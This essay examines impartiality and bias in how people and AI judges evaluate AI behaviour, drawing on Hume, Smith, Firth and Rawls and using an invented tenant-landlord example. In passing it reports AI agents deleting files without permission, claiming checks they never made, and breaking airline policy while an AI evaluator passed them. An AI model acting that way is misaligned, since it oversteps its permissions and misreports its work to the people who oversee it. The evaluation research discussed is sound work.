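# Impartiality and bias correction in evaluators' judgements of AI behaviour

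## What it means to judge AI behaviour impartially

When a person or AI model (the evaluator) judges how an AI system behaved, the verdict depends partly on the behaviour and partly on the evaluator. Evaluators can favour advice that suits their own position, systems they are used to, and replies that sound like their own. Impartial evaluation means trying to keep such influences out of a verdict, or to measure and correct for them afterwards. It takes its methods from psychology, statistics and software testing, and its central idea from moral philosophy. Writers in that field since David Hume and Adam Smith in the eighteenth century have asked what it takes to judge a matter without taking a side.

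### Who judges, and what the verdicts are for

Developers need verdicts to train their models. A worker picks the better of two replies to the same request, and the developer trains the model to produce more replies like the ones workers pick. These choices are called preference data. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card (the document on tests and safeguards that accompanies a release) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says in it that crowd workers help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its own staff ran most of the tests on the two models, but it also brought in outside evaluators, whose findings feed into its decision to launch. Audits by outsiders also depend on verdicts.

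Members of the public also judge AI models, for example by voting on Arena (2026), a website that began as LMArena at the University of California, Berkeley. On 22 November 2026 it ranked 427 models from 9,241,799 votes, with the first model at 1,527 points and the second at 1,520. If voters shared a bias worth seven points, it would be enough to close that gap. Most votes concern which reply people like better, but in October 2026 Arena also published an Alignment Index, which compares how 27 models behaved in 90,000 real sessions in which they used software tools. The failures it lists include deleting files without permission and claiming to have made checks that were never made.

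The evaluator is increasingly an AI model. A company whose AI agent handles customer requests has no answer key for each conversation, so it has a language model read the transcript and return a pass or fail. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, notes that practitioners treat this verdict as a substitute for checking the outcome.

### Partiality, familiarity and resemblance

An invented example helps separate the different influences on evaluators' judgements. Two assistants, A and B, answer the same requests about disputes between tenants and landlords. One tenant asks whether her landlord may keep the deposit to repaint a flat she has lived in for four years. Evaluators rate each reply from 1 (very poor) to 7 (excellent). Some evaluators are tenants, some are landlords, and some use A every day.

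A landlord gives B's reply a 3 because it explains to the tenant how to get her deposit back, and advice like this costs people like him money. He is being partial, which means favouring a side because of one's own interest, loyalty or group. Partiality need not be conscious, and he may sincerely find the reply "one-sided".

Another evaluator has used A for a year. She knows where A's warnings appear and finds the answer at once, while B's layout slows her down, so she scores A a point higher on replies of equal quality. Familiarity, the tendency to judge a system or style differently because one is used to it, can also lower A's score if its habits have begun to annoy her.

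A third evaluator has never used either assistant. Like A, he writes in short, cautious sentences and favours settling disputes out of court. If he rates A higher because of these similarities, he is influenced by resemblance, which means judging something differently because it is like oneself in manner, values or origin. Origin matters most when the evaluator is an AI model, because it may come from the same developer as the system it scores.

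One person can show all three, and they call for different remedies. Removing the assistants' names from the replies might reduce the effect of the daily user's loyalty to A. It would not reduce the landlord's bias, because the landlord can see from the advice itself whom it helps.

### Impartial in what respect, and towards whom?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) starts from a definition by the moral philosopher Bernard Gert. Someone is impartial in respect R with regard to group G if and only if what they do in respect R is not influenced by which members of G gain or lose by it. A claim that someone is impartial must therefore specify both the respect and the group. The encyclopedia gives the example of a professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial between her children in the care she gives them, though she prefers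 them to other people's children, and also impartial between the job candidates. The two kinds of impartiality are quite different, because she chooses between candidates on merit but does not base her care for her children on merit.

The question "Is this evaluator impartial?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies between whom and in what respect. The landlord has no stake in either assistant and may be perfectly impartial between A and B, but he is not impartial between tenants and landlords. The daily user may be impartial between tenants and landlords but not between A and B. The respect matters as much as the group, since the same landlord might score replies fairly for legal accuracy, where he can look up the statute, and unfairly for helpfulness, where he has only his own impression to go on. If an organiser recruits people with no ties to the makers of A or B, those people may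 still favour tenants or landlords.

Gert's definition also requires less than most people want from an evaluator. The encyclopedia gives the example of a parent who has promised an heirloom to one of two sons and then tosses a coin for it. The toss is impartial between the sons but wrong, because it ignores the promise. Similarly, an evaluator who rolled a die for every score would be impartial between A and B, but the scores would be useless because they would not depend on what was being judged.

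Gert's definition can also miss bias that comes from familiarity. Suppose the daily user does not care which assistant comes out ahead and would give B the same extra point if B adopted A's layout. Who gains has no influence on her scores, so she is impartial between the two by Gert's test, even though A gets a point for something other than the quality of its advice. The encyclopedia also describes an impartial choice more loosely, as one on which a certain sort of consideration has no influence. That description covers her case, but someone has to decide which considerations should have no influence.

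### Bias, noise and reasonable disagreement

Evaluators may score the same reply differently for different reasons. Suppose a housing lawyer, using a written scoring guide, has set 5 as the right score for B's reply about the deposit. Three groups of four evaluators then rate it.

| Evaluators | Scores | Average | Bias squared | Noise squared | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no stake | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
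| Hurried, no stake | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Landlords | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Noise is unsystematic scatter in judgements of the same case. The hurried group has a lot of it, but their errors cancel and their average is right. Bias is systematic error, which leans the same way across cases and does not average out. The landlords' average is two points too low, and their four scores suggest that a fifth landlord would also give about a 3. The last column shows the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared distances between each score and 5. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. The landlords agree with one another more than the hurried group do, but they are further from the right score.

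More evaluators would help the hurried group but not the landlords. If landlords' scores generally vary as much as these four do, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, sixteen landlords would give an average of 3 with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2.7 to 3.3. Four hundred would narrow the interval to between 2.93 and 3.07, but the right score would still be 5. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to leaderboards that respond to unreliable AI evaluators by running more comparisons. The same caution applies to public votes. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model enters the ranking once its rating has stabilised, after at least 1,000 votes. A stable rating has little noise left in it, but it may still reflect any bias the voters share.

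Whether an evaluator's leaning averages out depends on who else is judging. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein cite a study of American asylum cases, assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. They classify this as noise because the judges' leanings, though individually consistent, appear as scatter across the whole court. Similarly, one harsh evaluator among many drawn at random has little effect on the average, but if the organiser recruits only landlords, any leaning they share remains in the result.

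Evaluators can also differ without any of them making an error. In another request, the tenant says her heating has been off for a week, and B advises her to write to the landlord once more before going to a tribunal. Four evaluators give this reply 2, 2, 6 and 6. The two low scorers think B has left someone in the cold for the sake of politeness, while the two high scorers put more weight on her having to deal with this landlord for years. All four would give the same scores a month later. The average of 4 matches nobody's opinion, and the scoring guide doesn't address the disagreement.

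Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort judging tasks by how much disagreement to expect. Some tasks ask for what anyone can observe, such as how often a name occurs in a document, and disagreement there means that someone made a mistake. Other tasks have good guidelines but leave room for honest disagreement, as when an image is ambiguous. In a third kind, such as identifying sexist language, people have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, and there is no single correct label. Pressing for agreement in such tasks can do harm. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who refined their definitions of television violence until their coders agreed closely, and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among expert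 evaluators, too, as part of what needs explaining rather than as noise.

Bias is harder to identify when evaluators who differ in their values also differ in their interests. If the two 2s came from tenants and the two 6s from landlords, we could not tell from the scores alone whether the landlords value patience or their own convenience. A case with the roles reversed would help. Suppose a tenant is a week late with the rent, and B again advises one more letter before the tribunal, this time to the landlord. An evaluator who praised patience when the tenant had a cold flat but now calls it feeble has probably been favouring a side. This is evidence rather than proof, because a cold flat is more urgent than late rent for most people.

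### Biased by what standard?

The landlords' scores scatter as widely as the careful group's, and without the lawyer's 5 a reader could not tell which group was off. Kahneman and his co-authors compare this to looking at a shooting target from behind, where you can see how widely the shots are spread but not how far they are from the bull's-eye. Evaluators of AI are often in that position. Anthropic reports three chemistry experts' verdicts on Mythos 5.1. Two found its help comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a score of 0. A reader cannot tell from the scores alone who was wrong.

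Calling a judgement biased presupposes a standard that it departs from. This idea is central to the philosopher Thomas Kelly's *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), which defines a bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. *Bias*, a critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that this definition is too broad. A basketball referee who misunderstands one rule, and so makes the same wrong call equally often against both teams, departs from the rules systematically, yet most people would call him incompetent rather than biased. The objection fits ordinary usage, but the broad definition is more practical for someone who has to use evaluators' scores. An evaluator who wrongly believes that landlords may charge tenants for ordinary wear will mark down every correct reply on the subject, whichever model wrote it, and averaging in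 scores from more people with the same belief will not correct the error.

The firmest standard is a checkable fact, such as whether B gives the right legal deadline. Arena has added a leaderboard that takes the factual accuracy of replies into account alongside voters' preferences. Im ran AI agents through 2,160 simulated airline and retail requests and compared the final state of the database with an answer key. An AI evaluator that read the transcripts twice repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the answer key on only 56.2% of episodes. In one episode, the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy, the conversation ended pleasantly, and the evaluator passed it. But an answer key covers only outcomes. Im reports that, on the airline part of the same benchmark, Rabinovich and colleagues found that 8 to 17% of the agents' changes to data broke the policy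 even where the final state was correct.

A written rule goes further by specifying how an assistant ought to behave, but the difficulty then lies in applying it. Human annotators confirmed eleven changes in Im's data that the policy forbade. The ordinary AI evaluator passed at least ten of them, whether or not it was given the policy. A stronger model passed six without the policy. With it, that model caught all eleven but also failed most of the episodes that were correct. The philosopher Brad Hooker, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes whether people apply a rule impartially from whether the rule itself would pass an impartial assessment. If the scoring guide for A and B awarded points for "keeping the landlord's goodwill", an evaluator could apply it evenly to every reply and still produce scores that favour landlords.

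When neither facts nor rules settle a judgement, the evaluator's own verdict with the label hidden can serve as the standard. If a daily user of model A gives a reply 6 when she sees A's name on it and 5 when she does not, seeing the name has raised her score by one point. This comparison assumes only that like cases should be treated alike. Because it does not depend on what score the reply deserves, it cannot show that 5 was right. LMArena excludes votes from its rankings if users could see which model wrote which reply when they voted.

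The remaining standard is agreement across viewpoints. When tenants and landlords both give a reply a 6, neither side's interest explains the score well. Hume thought that moral judgement in general has to be made from a shared position like this. Agreement is a weaker standard than a fact, because people who disagree on one matter may share a bias on another. If the tenants and landlords all use the same AI model every day, they may agree that it is better than another, but their agreement would be no evidence against a bias towards the familiar.

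## Hume on correcting for nearness, acquaintance and likeness

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume (1711–1776) described the shared position from which people judge one another's characters. He thought that moral judgement depends on feeling. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, he thought that people use reason to find out the facts about a person, but that a purely rational being, with no feelings, could not tell virtue from vice. Feelings vary with one's position, so he needed the shared position to explain how people placed as differently as a tenant and a landlord could agree about anyone's conduct.

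### Why sympathy is uneven

Hume uses "sympathy" to mean the process by which one person comes to share what another feels, not pity or kindness. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he compares people to strings wound to the same tension, so that when one moves the rest move with it. He says that if he were present at a serious operation, the sight of the bandages and of the irons being heated would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon began. Approval also starts with sympathy. A generous woman's character tends to please the people around her, and we come to share their pleasure. This makes us pleased with her character, and for Hume this kind of pleasure is moral approval.

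An earlier section of the *Treatise*, *Of the love of fame*, explains why we share some people's feelings more than others'. Suppose a woman sees a man weeping. She first forms an idea of his grief, which she infers from his face. On Hume's theory, ideas and feelings differ only in force and liveliness, so an idea that becomes lively enough turns into the feeling itself. The extra liveliness comes from her awareness of herself, which is always vivid and enlivens her idea of anyone related to her. The closer the relation, the more of his grief she feels. All human beings are alike enough for some sympathy with one another, but a likeness in "manners, or character, or country, or language" makes sympathy easier. Nearness, family ties and acquaintance strengthen it further.

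This accounts for favouritism in evaluators who have no money at stake. A landlord rating advice about a stranger's deposit, for example, knows what it is like to repaint a flat between tenants, so he feels the other landlord's loss more than the tenant's relief. The theory offers at most an analogy for an evaluator who prefers assistant A because it writes as he does, since it is uncertain whether A has any feelings for him to share.

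### The same virtues in China and in England

Hume himself stated the objection that this unevenness raises against his theory. The Hume scholar Rachel Cohon calls it the variability objection. If approval comes from sympathy, it should rise and fall with sympathy. An English reader sympathises more with the English than with the Chinese, and more with friends than with strangers, but gives the same approval to the same qualities "in China as in England". Approval therefore seems to come from something other than sympathy.

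Hume replies that every theory that bases morality on feeling has this difficulty, because nobody takes as lively a pleasure in the virtues of an ancient Greek as in those of a friend. He then explains how esteem can stay the same while feeling varies. Our positions change all the time, and a stranger may soon become an acquaintance. Our positions also differ, and we could not discuss characters reasonably if each of us described them only as they looked from where we stood. To avoid these contradictions, we "fix on some steady and general points of view" and place ourselves there in thought.

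Bohlin (2009), in *Sympathy, Understanding, and Hermeneutics in Hume’s Treatise*, takes "steady" and "general" to mean different things. A steady point of view stays the same as one person's circumstances change, so an evaluator lacks it if her scores for A gradually rise as she gets used to A. A general point of view is the same from person to person, which is not true of a panel where tenants and landlords each score in favour of their own side.

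Hume compares this correction to one we make in judging what we see. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we do not say that it has become less beautiful, because we know how it would look from nearby. In his moral example, an employer may feel more love for a diligent and faithful servant than for Marcus Brutus, the Roman senator who helped to kill Julius Caesar, whom he knows only from history. But the employer does not call the servant's character more praiseworthy, because he knows that he would feel far more affection and admiration for Brutus if he were equally close to both men.

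Hume says that when we judge someone's character from an equal distance, we look at its effect on the people who deal with that person, whether they are our friends or strangers. We leave our own interest out, and do not blame a man for opposing us when his own interest is at stake. Later in the same section, Hume explains that we look to these people because spectators have different interests and would never agree if each consulted his own. Only the interests of the person they are judging, and of those connected with that person, look the same to all of them.

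Hume says that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least our language "where the sentiments are more stubborn and inalterable". People seldom heartily love what is far off and does them no good, and they seldom forgive opposition to their interests, however justifiable, but they can still judge fairly. In Hume's example, someone admires the fortifications of an enemy city for their strength while wishing they were gone. Similarly, an evaluator can prefer A and still score B fairly if she keeps the preference out of the score.

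### Correcting a score for assistant A

Hume was writing about people, but an evaluator can turn his remarks into a scoring procedure. For example, the woman who has used A every day for a year reads both assistants' replies to the tenant whose landlord wants to keep her deposit for repainting. She first gives A a 6 and B a 4.

1. She names her position. She knows A well and has hardly used B. She owns her home, so she has no stake in quarrels over rent.
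2. She asks how B would strike her if she knew it equally well. She lost time looking for B's answer, which comes at the end of the reply, but she remembers that A's answers were also hard to find in her first weeks. She puts the difference down to habit and raises B to 5.
3. She looks to the people whom the advice affects. Both assistants correctly tell the tenant that she does not have to pay for four years of ordinary wear. B also drafts a letter for her, which asks the landlord to list any real damage and so gives him a chance to make his case. A leaves her without a next step. B goes up to 6, and A comes down to 5.
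4. She gives the corrected verdict, 5 for A and 6 for B, although she still likes A better and will go on using it.

The second step is the least certain. People know from experience how different a face looks from twenty paces away than from close up. An evaluator who has only ever got used to one assistant has no comparable experience, and could sincerely add half a point or two points. Using B for a few weeks before scoring would give her a better basis for the correction than a guess.

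As Bohlin points out, we correct for distance by imagining equal nearness, and for self-interest by looking to those most affected. A landlord who has never used either assistant therefore mainly needs the third step. He asks what B's reply does for this tenant and her landlord, and ignores how such advice might harm his own interests. But he will find it easier to sympathise with her landlord, who is more like him. So he has to apply the second step to the people as well as to the assistants, and imagine that he knows the tenant as well as he knows his fellow landlords.

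The procedure gives evaluators no way to weigh one affected person against another, and the landlord loses whatever the tenant recovers from the deposit. Hume's remarks on justice help a little. A court may take money from a poor man and give it to a rich one, which looks harsh in isolation, but everyone benefits from the system of rules behind the decision. On this view, an evaluator should consider the effects of an assistant regularly telling people what the law entitles them to. A reply correctly telling a landlord that he can charge for a broken door then deserves as good a score as one that saves a tenant's deposit.

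Hume also judges a character by its tendency, even when bad luck prevents the good it would normally do. "Virtue in rags is still virtue," he writes. So B should not lose points just because the landlord threw the letter away. Hume treats a single action only as a sign of a lasting character, so one reply about a deposit is weak evidence about B. An evaluator who wants to judge the assistant itself needs to see how it answers other requests, including those from landlords.

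### What does the correction change?

Most commentators take Hume to mean that we feel moral approval unevenly and then correct for the unevenness. Chamberlain calls this the Correction Thesis in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the “Common Point of View”*, and counts Annette Baier, Cohon and Christine Korsgaard among its many supporters. On this reading, the daily user's extra approval of A is a moral sentiment that her position has distorted. Her corrected score expresses either a revised feeling or a belief about what she would feel without the distortion.

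Chamberlain argues that Hume cannot consistently hold this. He starts from Hume's case of "virtue in rags", in which we approve of a generous man alone in a dungeon, though nobody is there to benefit. Hume explains this by the mind's habit of passing from a type of character to its usual effects. Chamberlain compares this with Hume's example of a man hanging high up in a secure iron cage, who cannot help picturing a fall. In the same automatic way, thinking of someone as generous brings happiness to mind, and we approve without reflecting on whether anyone benefits. But if approval depends on the type of trait, it will be just as strong for a generous person in China as for one in England, and there will be no unevenness to correct.

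Chamberlain argues that a different set of feelings varies. Hume separates violent passions, such as love and anger, from calm ones, which are so quiet that we mistake them for reasoning. According to Chamberlain, only detailed ideas of particular things stir violent passions. He cites Hume's discussion of a vote in ancient Athens, where the citizens rejected a proposal knowing only that it would be advantageous and unjust. Hume thought they would have been more tempted if they had known what the advantage was. Moral approval is calm and comes from general ideas such as generosity. Chamberlain concludes that in Hume's later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), taking up the common point of view simply means expressing these calm sentiments and leaving out the violent ones. A man speaks for himself when he calls someone his "enemy", but he expects his hearers to agree when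 he calls him "vicious".

The usual reading has better textual support in the *Treatise*, where Hume says that the sentiments behind moral approval must vary with distance, and that all sentiments of praise or blame depend on how near we are to the person judged. Chamberlain acknowledges that several passages seem to support the Correction Thesis. He leaves open what Hume intended in the *Treatise* and rests his case on the *Enquiry*. Even there, he has to treat as misleading a footnote in which Hume speaks of correcting for lively sentiments of "love and approbation".

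The dispute affects where an evaluator should look for her mistake. If the usual reading is right, she should ask how much her position has inflated her approval. But her approval follows automatically from how she classifies the behaviour if Chamberlain is right, so she should check the classification. He imagines someone who thinks a colleague prudent for never spending money on social activities. When a friend points out that the colleague also shows little interest in other people, the person comes to see him as selfish and disapproves. The daily user could make a similar mistake if she thinks of A's warnings as "careful" and of B's, which are worded almost identically, as "fussy". She would have to compare the warnings side by side, because taking a point off for familiarity would not correct the classification.

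### An ideal observer or a joint effort?

Bohlin reads Hume as asking us to distinguish our actual feelings from those of an ideal observer, an imagined judge whose reactions set the standard. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, rejects this reading. He describes an ideal observer as someone who knows all the facts, is completely impartial and considers the effects on everyone. Hume's spectator, however, attends to a limited group, usually a "narrow circle" around the person being judged.

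Sayre-McCord bases his argument on the purpose of the standpoint. People need a shared standard because their views conflict, and not all the conflicts come from selfishness. A father may object to how another parent treats his son when that parent is acting out of concern for her own child. An all-knowing observer is a poor guide because nobody has access to its reactions. Sayre-McCord grants that our best estimates of those reactions might be enough to settle matters, but he thinks that people who disagree about how someone's character affects everyone will almost certainly disagree about what the observer would see. Similarly, two evaluators who disagree about whether tenants' rights push up rents would carry that disagreement into any estimate of how B's advice affects the whole city. They are more likely to agree about how the letter affects one tenant and one landlord.

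The drawback is that people outside the circle do not count. Sayre-McCord says the critic has to explain what reason we have to care about people for whom we have neither sympathy nor any other feeling. Loeb reports in *Stability and Justification, Another Look* that the philosopher Erin Kelly argues that theories based on sentiment risk approving distorted judgements, in which we care more for people inside our group than for outsiders.

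In *Hume's General Point of View*, Ben-Moshe (2020) collects further objections to the account in the *Treatise*. Members of the circle may themselves be biased. Our sympathy with them also varies with distance, so the unevenness remains. A person may also show different traits to different people, and an assistant can do the same. If B is patient with tenants who write fluently and curt with those who do not, an evaluator who sees only fluent requests will miss the curtness.

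Ben-Moshe answers that spectators have to construct the standpoint together. Each begins by sympathising with at least some of the people in the circles of the person they are judging, such as family or colleagues. They then compare what they have learned and how they reacted. One supplies facts that another lacked, and each can learn from the others' reactions how distance has affected her own. Their goal is full and unbiased knowledge of how the person's character affects everyone in these circles, though no single spectator is likely to reach it.

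Ben-Moshe offers this as a reconstruction and does not claim that Hume argued for it in the *Treatise*. He models it partly on Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), in which good critics set the standard of beauty by a joint verdict. He also draws on Taylor, who argues in *Hume on the Standard of Virtue* (2002) that the *Enquiry* improves on the *Treatise* by taking seriously the connection between moral authority and public debate.

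The proposal brings back some of the difficulty that Sayre-McCord found in ideal observers, since people can disagree about what full knowledge would show. But in practice it helps with the weakest step of the correction, where the daily user has to guess how much habit has added to A's score. Talking to someone who has used B for a year and finds its answers at a glance gives her some evidence.

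### When everyone shares the prejudice

Discussion is unlikely to correct a bias that everyone taking part shares, and Hume's theory explains why people who talk to one another so often share biases. Sympathy passes on opinions as well as feelings, which Hume thinks is why people of the same nation think so much alike. The process that lets us share a stranger's pleasure can therefore also spread a prejudice through a whole country.

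*Hume on Structural Prejudices (Including His Own)*, by Noorloos, takes Hume himself as an example. Hume thought that prejudiced people rashly form general rules, such as that an Irishman cannot have wit, and keep applying them even when they meet an Irishman who is plainly good company. Yet in a footnote to his essay "Of National Characters", Hume wrote that he suspected black people were naturally inferior to white people, and claimed that they had no arts or sciences. Noorloos argues that Hume's place in a slave-trading society probably contributed to his ignorance, since he had few good sources to read and many of his readers and employers stood to benefit from such views. Noorloos considers the case for this strong but not conclusive, and still holds Hume responsible for what he wrote.

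The correction described above could miss an error of this kind. Suppose a landlord asks B whether to let a flat to someone who has just arrived from abroad, and B advises him to demand six months' rent in advance. Four tenants and four landlords rate the reply. None is used to B, but all eight believe newcomers do not pay their rent, and all give the reply a 6. When they consider the people who deal with the landlord, they think of his present tenants, who lose nothing.

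Hume's theory allows for corrections. The evaluators could widen the circle to include the applicant. Ben-Moshe notes that Hume mostly speaks only of those who have dealings with a person, but that a ruler's circles can include all the country's citizens. The evaluators could also check their beliefs about newcomers against rent records. In the *Enquiry*, as Chamberlain recounts, people who think that luxury leads to faction and civil war approve of taxing it heavily, but change their moral view once they come to believe that it improves society.

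But someone has to notice that a repair is needed. Hume's spectators leave their own points of view because they keep contradicting one another, but these eight evaluators don't contradict one another. Noorloos notes that critics attacked Hume's views on race during his lifetime, among them the Scottish philosopher James Beattie in 1770. To get a similar challenge to B's advice, the organiser would have to recruit people likely to make one, such as tenants who have recently arrived from abroad.

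## Impartial spectators, ideal observers and the veil of ignorance

Adam Smith (1723–1790), a friend of Hume's, agreed with him that moral judgement begins with sympathy. But while Hume's spectators consider the people around the person they are judging, Smith's spectator has no involvement in the matter. In the twentieth century, the American philosophers Roderick Firth and John Rawls proposed stricter forms of this detachment. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has since argued that Rawls lost something that Smith had understood.

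### Smith's third person

In Adam Smith's theory, we approve of someone's feeling when we imagine ourselves in their situation and find that we feel the same. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* traces how Smith builds a standard of judgement on this idea in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). By living among other people, we learn to see our own conduct as they see it. We also notice that some of them have their facts wrong or have a stake in the matter. Because we want to deserve praise as well as receive it, we stop relying on these people and imagine a spectator who is well informed and has no stake. Smith says that when our interests conflict with someone else's, we have to look at both through "the eyes of a third person" who is tied to neither side.

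The landlord who gave B's reply a 3 was annoyed that B had told a tenant how to get her deposit back. He can test this reaction by imagining someone who neither rents nor lets property, and who knows that tenants do not have to pay for ordinary wear. That person would not share his annoyance, so he disregards it. If he also thinks B's draft letter sounds threatening, he can keep that complaint, because an uninvolved person might well agree. He raises the score to 5.

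Ben-Moshe points out that Smith describes two ways of imagining another person's situation. Early in the book we imagine ourselves in it, and near the end we imagine being the other person in it. The landlord has savings, so if he imagines himself losing a deposit, it seems like a nuisance. But this tenant needs the money for her next flat. If he imagines being her, he sees why a letter that is ready to send is worth more than a correct statement of the law, and he may raise his rating to 6.

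From the third person's position, each party is only "one of the multitude", as Smith puts it. An evaluator who takes this position can't count the landlord's loss for more just because he is a landlord too. He must still decide how much weight to give the loss, and Smith offers no formula for that.

### Firth's ideal observer

The "ideal observer" that Firth described in 1952 has far greater powers than Smith's spectator. It knows every non-moral fact, past and future, and can imagine anyone's experience perfectly. It has no particular interests and no emotions, but is otherwise "normal". Firth acknowledged that any plausible description of it would be a partial description of God. On his theory, calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way.

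No evaluator can have these powers, but the list is useful for finding faults in a verdict. The landlord can ask whether he knows the law on wear, whether he has pictured the tenant's position, whether he stands to lose by the advice, and whether he is still angry about a dispute of his own. Firth's procedure differs most from Smith's on the last question. If the tenant's landlord has invented the damage, Smith's spectator feels some indignation on her behalf and can tell whether B's sympathy for her is in proportion. Firth's observer feels nothing, so it must assess B's sympathetic opening in some other way.

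Complete knowledge also makes it less clear what the evaluator is judging. Suppose the tenant did not mention that her dog had scratched the doors. An ideal observer would know this and may think that she should not get the whole deposit back, but B could respond only to what she told it. The organiser has to say whether evaluators should score B's advice against all the facts or only against what the tenant told it.

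Other critics share Sayre-McCord's doubt that anyone could know what such a being would approve of. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that even people who managed to take up this standpoint would have no independent way to confirm that they had. Margaret Urban Walker complains that philosophers preoccupied with godlike judges neglect the skills that friends, teachers and counsellors use to find out what a situation is like for the people in it.

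Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we need only predict the observer's reactions, just as we can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. Firth was explaining what makes an act right, and did not tell people to imitate the observer when they deliberate. Firth's followers can therefore use any method that works, including Friedman's own method of talking with people who notice prejudices we cannot see in ourselves. They can also learn from people of exemplary character. Kawall's example is Dorothy Day, who founded a house for the homeless in New York during the Great Depression.

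Kawall's defence works best where people can check how reliable they are. Evaluators don't need omniscience to see that B was wrong to give a tenant a deadline that had already passed. The defence helps less with B's advice to the tenant whose heating had been off for a week, which four evaluators gave scores ranging from 2 to 6. All four can claim to be predicting the ideal observer's verdict correctly, and there are no past verdicts to test their predictions against. Kawall accepts that people will get some complex cases wrong and says the same is true of every plausible moral theory, but those are the cases on which an organiser most needs help.

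Richard Brandt, who had supported a theory of this kind in his early work, later doubted that a purely disinterested being would support any moral system at all, since it might not care. Defenders can add compassion and practical wisdom to the observer's qualities, but defining the observer as always judging correctly would not help us work out which judgements are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that adding qualities soon makes the idea useless, because people who are not wise themselves do not know what a wise observer would choose.

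Compassion seems a safer addition than wisdom, because it does not assume that we already know the right answer. An evaluator can care about both the tenant and her landlord without caring more about one of them. The evaluator needs to be free of a particular interest in either side. Someone who does not care whether anyone's heating comes back on is no fairer a judge of B's advice to wait, and may not see why a week matters.

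### Choosing the rules without knowing one's place

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is about choosing principles rather than judging particular cases. Rawls imagines self-interested people who have to agree on the principles of their society. They know general facts about history and the world, but a "veil of ignorance" hides from them who they are, what position they will occupy and what they think makes a good life. Nobody can therefore shape a principle to suit themselves. Rawls meant this only for the most general principles of justice, so anyone who uses it to write a scoring guide is extending it.

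Under this procedure, the landlord and the other evaluators first choose the scoring rules as if they did not know which of them rented and which let, instead of starting by correcting his 3. A rule that gave points for "keeping the landlord's goodwill" would worry anyone who might turn out to be a tenant. Everyone could more easily accept a rule that rewarded telling users accurately what the law entitles them to, whichever side they are on. B's reply about the deposit does well under that rule, so the result is close to the one from Smith's procedure. However, the landlord still has to apply the rule knowing he is a landlord, and he may then look harder for inaccuracies in B's reply than in one that helps a landlord.

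There is also a dispute about which rules people would choose. Suppose developers will train assistants to score well under whichever rule people choose, and four groups of equal size would benefit by the following invented amounts.

| Scoring rule | Tenants without a lease | Tenants with a lease | Landlords with one flat | Landlords with many flats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward advice that people can follow without a lawyer | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
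| Reward advice that settles most disputes quickly | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Rawls thought people behind the veil would make the worst position they might end up in as good as possible, a strategy called maximin. They would choose the first rule, because 4 is better than 2. The economist John Harsanyi thought they should assume an equal chance of landing in each position, which favours the highest average and therefore the second rule.

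### What people choose behind a veil

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments on the veil of ignorance, with more than 6,000 participants. In the basic design, participants first considered a dilemma as if they did not know which of the people affected they would be, and then judged the ordinary version. A control group saw only the ordinary version. One dilemma was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. The rest concerned a medical decision, a real donation to a more or a less effective charity, and policy on self-driving cars.

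Participants who had first reasoned behind the veil later made more choices that favoured the greater good. According to Huang and colleagues, anchoring (the pull of an earlier answer), reasoning about probabilities and general perspective-taking do not explain the effect.

In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues studied people with a stake in the answer. During the COVID-19 crisis, they asked participants which policy on scarce ventilators they would prefer if they did not know whether they were younger or older. In a study of 414 people and a replication with 1,276, this reasoning moved preferences towards saving younger patients and reversed older participants' opposition to doing so. The researchers conclude that it eliminated self-serving bias. This is the nearest parallel to the landlord's case, but some older participants may have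 objected on the principle that every life counts equally, and a change of answer does not show which motive weakened.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the method to AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and kept 2,101 after excluding those who failed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small bonus. The other three were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant could add to the harvest. Participants chose between two principles for the assistant. It could help the most disadvantaged players, or it could collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose behind the veil, before they learned which field was theirs,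 and others chose afterwards.

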